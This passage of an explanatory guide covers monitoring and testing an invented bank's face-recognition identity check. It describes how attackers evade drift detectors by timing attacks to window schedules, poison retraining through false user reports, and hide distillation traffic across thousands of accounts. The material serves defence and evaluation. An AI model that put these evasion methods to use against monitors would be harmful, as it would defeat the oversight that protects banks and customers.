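*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that monitored accuracy is biased when the decision affects which labels (the correct answers) arrive, and that waiting longer doesn't remove the bias. If labels are late for reasons unrelated to the decision or the answer, monitored accuracy is out of date but otherwise sound. Drift detectors that track a model's errors are biased in the same way because they use only the verified cases.

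Card companies' investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and a payment that raised no alert gets its true label only if the customer reports it, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). In the system described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), one of two classifiers trains on recent alerts that investigators have checked. A new type of fraud that raises no alerts is therefore missing from the data meant to keep that classifier current.

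### How attacks blend into ordinary traffic

Drift statistics are poor at detecting rare attacks. Suppose the bank divides match scores into ten bands, each of which held a tenth of users in the reference period. If 1% of users are now attackers and they all score in the top band, the PSI is 0.0009. It would not reach 0.2 until about 19% of users were attackers.

Drift measures calculated from inputs alone fail completely when attacks look like ordinary use. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of drift measures detected every change that altered the inputs, but missed the one in which the inputs looked the same and their relation to fraud was different. No statistic calculated from inputs alone could have detected that change, and fraudsters who copy the habits of honest customers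 are trying to produce this kind of change.

An attacker can also exploit the schedule of a drift detector. Many detectors compare two windows of data, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that such detectors cannot detect some changes. If a detector compares each window with the one before it, it misses any pattern that repeats once per window. Suppose a bank compares each 24 hours with the previous 24. A gang that attacks between two and three every morning might set off an alarm on the first night, but after that every window contains the same share of attacks.

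In simulations, detectors missed the streams that the theory predicted they would miss, but a detector with a different window often caught them, so running several detectors with different windows helps. An attacker would also need to know or guess the window length. Testing for this evasion is still reasonable because, as *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out, most detectors treat drift as independent of the model in use, whereas attackers change their behaviour in response to the model.

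Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large campaign that was hard to detect from individual requests. The company accuses the AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

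A single prompt could look harmless. Anthropic found the pattern only by comparing accounts, which showed, for example, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Monitoring accuracy would not have revealed it, because Claude may well have answered all of these prompts correctly.

### How attackers falsify feedback

User reports are easy to manipulate because anyone can send one. Elie Bursztein, who has worked on Gmail's defences against spam, describes two attacks he has seen in practice. In "model skewing", attackers pollute the training data to shift the classifier's boundary between good and bad in their favour. In "feedback weaponization", they abuse the channels users have for reporting problems. At the invented bank, rejected impostors could press a button marked "this was a mistake". If the bank retrained the check on those reports without verifying them, it would train the software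 to accept masks.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. They also found a way to stop a victim from receiving particular emails. SpamBayes was a simple filter, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to face recognition, but a company that retrains on user reports should find out how many false reports its own system can tolerate.

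### Random audits and their size

Checking users at random avoids many of these problems, because whether staff examine a case no longer depends on the model or on complaints. But attackers are rare, so a random sample may include none. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a random audit of 1,000 users will include no attackers 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} = 0.37$). Staff would need to audit about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one.

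Even that is optimistic, because the bank mainly wants to find the attackers who got in, and they make up only six in 10,000 users. The reviewer also has to recognise them, which is hard when the only evidence is the photograph the software wrongly accepted.

| What the bank wants from the audit | Users to audit |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of including an attacker | 3,000 |
| 95% chance of including an attacker who got in | 5,000 |
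| 95% chance of spotting one, if reviewers recognise half | 10,000 |
| The share who got in, to within a fifth either way, with perfect reviewers | 160,000 |

The bank may do better to spend the money on improving each audit, for instance by contacting the passport's owner through an address it obtained elsewhere. It should also audit cases that its detector has flagged, because those audits find more attackers per hour of work. But it has to report flagged cases separately from the random sample or weight the two groups, because flagged cases are not typical of its users. The random sample should also include a few rejected applicants, so that the bank learns about customers who left without complaining.

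Old audits also lose value. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past results cannot establish today's risk without a further assumption. Until the answers for recent cases arrive, the bank's records would look the same whether all the cases approved since the last completed audit were honest or all were fraudulent. Deng proposes adding an allowance for change to the estimated risk, in proportion to the average age of the evidence. If the bank assumes that fraud grows by at most 0.01 percentage points a month, evidence that is three months old adds 0.03 points. The bank has to choose that rate in advance, and a gang with a new kind of mask could make fraud grow faster than that within days.

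Deng simulated such audits on three financial datasets. With no allowance for change, the method let software decide between 67% and 84% of cases, while staff still reviewed between 24% and 46%. The two shares add up to more than 100% for each dataset because staff also audited some of the automated cases. Auditing too little delayed when the software could take over, and auditing too much eventually created more work than it saved.

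### Planted test attacks

The bank can also have its own testers attack the system, as GAO did. The testers wear masks of volunteers' faces, use the ordinary app and apply at random times. The staff who review cases don't know which applicants are testers. Afterwards, the bank closes the test accounts and removes the test pictures from its training data.

Because the bank knows about every planted attack, it can measure how many succeed without waiting for victims to complain. Suppose it plants 50 a month and about 30 (60%) normally succeed. It could set an alert for any month in which 37 or more succeed. If the true success rate were still 60%, chance would trigger the alert in about one month in 36. If it rose to 80%, the alert would trigger in 89% of months.

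This measures how well the check stops the testers' attacks, but not how many real attackers there are or whether they have a better method. GAO likewise warns against generalising from its 20 illustrative cases to all enrollees. Those cases prove that the marketplace accepted invented people, which is a good reason to fix the controls, but they do not show how many other enrolments are false.

### Following up later

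Some frauds are discovered only with time, so the bank should review old decisions. It should group applicants by the month they applied, because otherwise the newest month always looks the safest. Suppose that in earlier months, 40% of the frauds eventually discovered were reported within 30 days. If the latest month has produced 24 reports after 30 days, the bank can expect about 60 in total.

Thieves can make this estimate too low by waiting longer before they use new accounts. If only 20% of frauds then surface within 30 days, the bank will receive 12 reports and expect 30 frauds when there are 60.

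Comparing records can reveal cases that nobody reports. GAO found nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers that people had used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2024. But Bagdoyan reports that the marketplace allows several enrolments per number so that the real holder can still enrol after an identity theft or a typing error. A duplicate therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud.

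Follow-up can also produce wrong answers. Appleby (2026) reports in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* that the US government removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans in an anti-fraud effort and later restored some of them. Anyone who had already recorded all 760,000 as confirmed fraud would have trained their next model on some doubtful labels.

### Estimating missed attacks from two detectors

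Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The bank can do the same with two detectors. Suppose one finds 40 attacks and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The second detector caught 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it also catches half of all attacks, its 50 finds imply a total of

$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100.$$

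Together the detectors found 70 different attacks, so they missed an estimated 30. With such small numbers, chance alone gives the estimated total of 100 a margin of error of about 24 either way, so the detectors could have missed as few as 6 attacks or as many as 54.

The bigger risk is that the same attacks evade both detectors. Suppose there were 100 attacks with wigs, which the detectors catch independently, and another 100 with good silicone masks, which neither catches. The bank would see the same counts of 40, 50 and 20 and still estimate 30 missed attacks, when the true number is 130.

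This is likely when attackers adapt. *Attacks against machine learning: an overview* explains that Gmail combines a reputation system with several classifiers so that spammers have to get past all of them at once. That is a good defence, but a message that evades every layer appears in none of the counts. The detectors should therefore use evidence as different as possible, such as the face for one and the movement of money for the other. Even then, the bank should treat the estimate as a minimum.

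The estimate can also be too high. If one detector specialises in masks and the other in phone screens, they will rarely find the same attack, and this small overlap will make the formula overestimate how many attacks were missed. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so staff need to confirm each case before counting it.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Staff auditing 5,000 users a month would see all of those users' faces and passports and find about three successful impostors. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted to know how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and they quote another research team on a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of activity can still identify someone.

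Organised attacks make this choice harder. Anthropic found its fraudulent accounts partly by comparing payment methods and internet addresses, which can also be used to trace ordinary customers. A bank could keep full pictures only for flagged cases and a random sample, store scores and device details for everyone else, and delete all of it after a fixed period. But if it deletes the pictures after 30 days and a victim complains after 90, nobody can check whether the same mask was used to open other accounts.

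### When to test again

The bank should also use monitoring to detect when its earlier test results no longer apply. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, including whether results should expire on a fixed schedule or after particular events. A system under attack needs both. A fixed schedule can be far too slow. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the bank still needs a schedule in case it doesn't notice an event.

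For the invented identity check, the list could look like this.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, threshold or app version | Ordinary users, and every attack that has ever worked |
| 37 or more of a month's 50 planted attacks succeed | The current defences, with adaptive attacks |
| A confirmed fraud by an unlisted method | That method and variations on it |
| PSI above 0.2 | Accuracy on a fresh sample of ordinary users |
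| Higher account limits or a new country | The threat model first, then the tests that depend on it |
| Six months without a full test | Everything |

One serious incident should be enough to trigger a test even if the average has barely moved, since Waymo's crash rate did not reveal the problem with closed freeways. Each trigger also needs a named person responsible for it and an agreed response, such as sending more applicants to staff for review until the new results are in. Attackers may deliberately set off alerts so that tired staff raise the threshold, so the bank should plant new test attacks whenever anyone changes the threshold.

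## Combining the results into a deployment decision

A bank that has tested its identity check with volunteers, impostors, poor light and confused applicants has several figures that measure different things. Whoever decides whether to open the service, and on what terms, needs those figures in one place, with enough detail to judge how far to rely on each.

### Reporting the results side by side

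A table with one row per condition is a good way to combine the results. The example bank is now considering a defence that asks applicants to turn their heads while the camera records. These are invented results with the defence on and up to five tries allowed.

| Condition | Result | Uncertainty | Effort | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 97.5% correct | ±0.3 points | 10,000 attempts by volunteers | Customers abroad |
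| Dim light (10 lux) | 91% correct | ±3 points | 300 attempts | Dim light with old phones |
| Confused applicants | 80% reach the result the bank wants | ±6 points | 200 recruits | People under real stress |
| Realistic impostor, worst type of fake | 10% of attempts succeed | 6% to 15%, if attempts are independent | Two testers, two weeks, five attempts with each of 40 passports | Fake video fed straight to the app |
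| Impostor who knows how the system works | No result | Unknown | None | Everything |

The range of 6% to 15% for impostors covers only the methods that two testers thought of in two weeks, so a reader needs the effort column to judge it. The last row has no result but should stay in the table, because without it a manager could assume that the 10% also covers attackers with inside knowledge.

Readers also need to know who did the testing. The research organisation NORC tested an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. Its *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) defines red-teaming as work by "independent evaluators" and discloses that the testers were five NORC staff members. This disclosure lets readers judge whether the testers were independent enough.

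### Whether to merge the results into one score

There is a reasonable case for a single score, because the bank has to make one decision and whoever reads five rows will weigh them somehow. Colleagues can challenge written weights more easily than a manager's general impression. A single score also makes it harder for a supplier to advertise only its best row. In another field, technology risk, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends expressing risks in common financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources between them.

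But the choice of weights can determine the answer. Adding the new defence to the invented check lowers its accuracy on ordinary users from 98% to 97.5% and raises the share of attackers it stops from 40% to 90%.

| Way of merging the two figures | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by how common each group is (one attacker in 1,000) | 97.94% | 97.49% |
| Equal weights | 69% | 94% |
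| Worst figure only | 40% | 90% |

A bank that weighted each result by how often its condition occurs would reject a defence that prevents five-sixths of the frauds that would otherwise succeed. Weighting the results equally favours the defence, but it amounts to assuming that half the applicants are attackers. Using only the worst result is cautious, but a change that helped every honest customer would not improve the score.

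A merged score also hides missing tests. If the bank averages whatever results it has, it can get a better score by never testing the impostor with inside knowledge. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, complain that reports of a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely explain 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions. They want decision-makers to have three layers of evidence, covering what a model can do in principle, what happens in a particular setting, and what happens across many organisations over time. They are promoting a forum that would run such studies for sponsors, but their complaint also applies to an average of the five rows above.

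Nobody can recover the table's rows from a merged score. Expected loss is also a single figure, but its weights are costs and frequencies that people can check. The bank can publish it alongside the table, and a reader who disagrees with a weight can redo the sum.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine several kinds of test while keeping the separate results visible. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) required three levels of testing for every application. Model testing checks claimed abilities with scripted prompts. In red teaming, people try to break the application's rules, and in field testing, people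 use it normally and then answer questions about it.

NIST used harmless tasks to represent more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes, which represented guarding dangerous information. Meal Planner had to respect people's diets and represented the risk of serving some groups worse than others. Pathfinder gave travel advice and represented the risk of confident false statements. Withholding permitted information counted as a violation, as did releasing forbidden information, so an application could not do well by refusing everything. A weakness of using harmless tasks is that a volunteer seeking a plot twist may try less hard than a criminal seeking something valuable.

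Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, according to NIST (2025). The scoring method, called the Contextual Robustness Index, puts annotators' labels and testers' answers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how it combines them in a tree:

1. Average the responses to each question.
2. Average the questions, separately for annotators and testers.
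3. Average those two scores to get one for each level of testing.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall risk.

Some of the field-testing steps use a median instead of an average, and model testing uses only annotators' labels. NIST published example results for three of the applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
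| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest level prevents a good result in one kind of test from cancelling a bad result in another. But A's overall score comes from red teaming, B's from field testing and C's from scripted prompts. Someone who saw only 2.88 and 6.30 would not know that. NIST warns against comparing the three because they are different applications doing different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty.

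When results are combined by taking the maximum, a score from a small sample can also determine the outcome. The script for the meal planner had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and Greenberg's team attributes C's high score to small samples. Field testers' answers about C gave a risk of only 2.03. The testers may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

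The choice between a median and a mean affected application B's risk score. The field testers' five scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, so their median was 5.00 and their mean was 3.33. Using the mean would have cut the overall risk from 4.29 to 3.55 and made red teaming the highest-scoring level.

Across the three applications, opinions were more favourable than unfavourable, but there were recurring complaints about unnatural dialogue, unnecessary information and broken rules. Annotators found a violation in 29% of the yes-or-no judgements that NIST labels non-calibrated and in 18% of the calibrated ones, so it is unclear how often the rules were broken. The difference could come from how annotators applied the definition or from which dialogues each set covered. Neither figure measures how often the applications would fail in ordinary use, because the dialogues included attacks.

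NIST deliberately kept the pilot small. Greenberg and colleagues' results draw on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 sessions. The index was designed with ten dimensions, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability. All the applications were text-based, so the pilot did not cover physically hostile conditions.

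The NIST pilot's questionnaire, in which red-teamers report how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort they needed and whether they changed strategy, is still a useful model for the effort column. The tree includes the answer about successful attacks but not the one about effort, so an application that took an hour to break could score the same as one that took a minute. NIST is working on measures of uncertainty and intends to explore weights. Neither the AI RMF nor NIST's companion document to the pilot sets a pass mark, so a company would still have to decide whether a score of 4.29 is acceptable.

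### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST chose the scenarios and levels of testing in ARIA, but its newer draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), leaves those choices to each organisation. NIST announced the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. An organisation builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the invented bank, a red-team exercise might be an Event and resistance to impostors might be a Block.

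*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages. The organisation sets out what it wants to know in "articulate and organize", decides what to measure and how in "define and construct", runs the tests in "apply and measure", and interprets the results for decision-makers in "synthesize and interrogate".

The framework allows tests under hostile conditions but does not appear to require them. NIST says organisations can apply it "as needed", and Marks, a risk consultant, reports that it contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. If the bank's only objective in the first stage is to let customers open accounts quickly, it can complete the other three stages without testing the system against impostors. The same can happen under the AI RMF if nobody records an attacker in its Map function.

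Marks considers this flexibility a strength. He says the draft discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target. A compulsory list of attacks would encourage developers to prepare only for that list. But NIST could avoid this by naming no attacks and requiring organisations either to test against attackers or to explain why they did not. Marks comes close to this when he suggests that managers ask "What didn't we test?" before relying on an evaluation.

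### The cost of the defended identity check

The invented bank's new defence cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 10% and raises errors on ordinary users from 2% to 2.5%. With one attacker per 1,000 users and frauds that cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the expected cost per user is

$$0.999 \times 0.025 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0.10 \times 1{,}000 = 0.12,$$

down from 0.62. But the bank allows five tries. If attackers use them all and the attempts are independent, 41% get in and the cost is 0.43.

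The 0.62 also allows only one attempt. Five independent attempts without the defence would let in 99% of attackers.

| Cost per user (invented) | One attempt per attacker | Five attempts per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Defence | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The defence therefore saves 80% if attackers try once and 57% if they try five times. It may save less, because the original red team's 60% was the share of passports that worked within five attempts. If the bank uses that result as its baseline, the 0.62 already includes retries, and the defence saves only 30% by reducing it to 0.43.

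The 41% also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers' 20 successes in 200 attempts all came from four passports that worked every time, only 10% of attackers would get in, however often they tried, and the cost would stay at 0.12. The bank can check this by counting how many different passports produced the successes in the test log.

The defence is better than no defence on all these readings. It adds only 0.005 ordinary errors per user. If attackers try once, the harm it prevents outweighs the harm from those errors unless fewer than about one user in 100,000 is an attacker, or a fraud does less harm than about ten ordinary errors.

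Deciding whether to open the service at all is harder. Suppose the alternative is a video call with staff for every applicant, which costs 0.30 per user, nearly all of it in wages. The defended check is much cheaper if attackers try once, but more expensive if they try five times.

Attackers can also respond by leaving or by arriving in greater numbers. At $100 a passport, a thief spends about $1,000 per opened account if 10% of passports work, but only about $244 if 41% do. If an account brings in $800, thieves have a reason to continue only in the second case. With five attempts each, the cost falls to 0.13 if three-quarters of the attackers leave, and rises to 0.84 if their number doubles because another bank has tightened its checks.

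The assumed cost of fraud matters just as much. If a fraud cost 100 units instead of 1,000, the defended check would cost 0.07 even with five attempts, and the bank would have little reason to pay for the video calls.

### Rules for making the decision

The bank could set a limit for each condition, for example that at least 95% of ordinary customers get the right answer and at most 30% of stolen passports let an impostor in. Limits are easy to audit, and they suit harms that should not offset each other and errors that nobody can put a price on. But they can be arbitrary, and testers who know the limit may stop looking for better attacks once the system passes. A system can also appear to pass because the test was small. If 10 of 40 stolen passports work, the measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could be as high as 41%. The bank should set the limits before testing, compare them with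 the worst plausible rate for each condition, and treat an untested condition as a failure unless somebody signs an exception.

Expected loss suits frequent, moderate losses that a company can estimate and afford. It is also a natural way to choose between options that all meet the minimums. It works badly when the inputs are guesses, and the average can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose 100 attackers each have an independent 10% chance of defrauding a bank. The bank expects 10 frauds and will rarely see more than 20. If all 100 use the same mask, and there is a 10% chance that it works every time and a 90% chance that it never works, the bank still expects 10 frauds but has a 10% chance of suffering 100.

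Irreversible harm also makes the decision harder. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans to AI agents. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far it spreads. They prove that detection and attempts to undo the damage cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but they assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. At the invented bank, a three-day hold on outgoing payments would give staff time to stop a transfer, so detection would still be useful. Without the hold, the money might be gone before staff reviewed the transfer.

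A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, suits harms that are too rare or too severe to estimate from tests. It sets out a claim, the reasons for believing it, and the evidence and assumptions behind each reason. The bank's claim might be that it can absorb its losses from impostors:

| Reason | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Most stolen passports will fail | The red team's 200 attempts | Real attackers do no better than the testers |
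| Nobody can keep retrying | Software tests of the attempt limit | The bank recognises a passport when it appears on a second phone |
| A thief cannot take much | Software tests of the payment cap | Staff do not waive the cap for a plausible caller |

The first assumption is the weakest, because the bank has not tested against an attacker with inside knowledge. Such an argument fails when the people who want to launch the system write it and nobody challenges it, because a long, confidently written document can hide one unsupported step. Someone with no stake in the launch should try to break the argument, just as testers try to break a defence.

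The bank can use all three rules. It can discard the options that miss a minimum, use expected loss to choose among the rest, and write an argument to cover what it could not measure.

### Restricting the system or switching it off

The bank can also open the service with restrictions. A real bank would have to consider them anyway, because US bank examiners now have a framework for assessing AI (OCC, 2026) that includes permitted use, human controls, testing and operational resilience.

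Allowing two tries instead of five would let in 19% of attackers, if attempts are independent. If it also raises ordinary errors to 3.5%, because honest customers lose retries too, the cost is 0.22, less than the 0.30 for video calls. But if 15% of attempts succeed, the top of the testers' range, the cost rises to 0.31, slightly more than video calls. The limit also has to apply to the passport, because a thief can easily get around a limit on each phone by switching phones.

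A cap on outgoing payments in an account's first month would make the decision safer. If it halves the loss from each fraud, the cost falls to 0.13 and stays below 0.30 until about 31% of attempts succeed. The bank would then be right to open even if attackers were three times as successful as its testers. The cap would also prevent some honest customers from paying their rent from the new account, and the bank should add that to the cost.

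Applicants whom the software rejects can have a video call with staff. Testers need to attack this route too, since an impostor can cover the camera to reach a person, who may be easier to fool. Most of the successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1's browser agent, for instance, were against an older model that answered in its place. The bank also needs enough staff to take the calls, because an error rate of 3.5% among 100,000 applicants could mean about 3,500 calls, and shutting down the software would send every applicant to the same queue.

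Under MANAGE 2.4 of the AI RMF, organisations should have ways to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so should know that they are. The bank has to define "inconsistent" with a number. If it plants 50 test attacks a month with two tries each, it should expect nine or ten to succeed. If it stopped automatic approvals whenever 16 or more succeeded, chance alone would stop them in about one month in 50, and a doubling of the success rate would stop them in about 85% of months. The person on duty needs the authority to stop approvals without waiting for a meeting.

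The bank should decide in advance what has to happen before it restarts automatic approvals. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers a different problem, AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, but its order of steps applies here too. An organisation shuts down the activity, then verifies and strengthens its containment before resuming. For the bank, this means fixing the weakness and having testers attack the fix before restarting.

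### A one-page record

An organisation can attach a single page to its AI RMF documentation, with the side-by-side table in the top half and the following fields in the bottom half. The entries are for the invented bank.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and permitted use (MAP 1.1) | Identity check with head-turn defence; new personal accounts in one country |
| Attacker considered (MAP 5.1, MEASURE 2.7) | Impostor with 40 stolen passports, $100 for each and two weeks |
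| Operating envelope (MEASURE 2.5) | 10 to 50,000 lux, supported phones; other applicants go to staff |
| Minimums, set before testing | Ordinary customers: 95% correct. Stolen passports: at most 30% work. Both met on current estimates |
| Expected cost per user | 0.13, against 0.30 for video calls |
| What would reverse the decision | More than 31% of attempts succeed, or attackers exceed one user in 360 |
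| Not tested, and why (MEASURE 1.1) | Impostor with inside knowledge: no budget until March. Fake video: no equipment. Error rate with two tries: estimated, to be checked in the first month |
| Restrictions | Two tries per passport; payment cap for one month; video call after rejection |
| Monitoring (MEASURE 2.4) | 50 planted attacks a month, random audits, list of retest triggers |
| Shutdown (MANAGE 2.4) | Duty fraud manager stops automatic approvals at 16 planted successes; restart only after a new adaptive test |
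| Disagreement | Head of the red team wanted the inside-knowledge test before launch |
| Decision, owner and expiry (MANAGE 1.1) | Open with restrictions; chief risk officer; expires after six months or with any new version |
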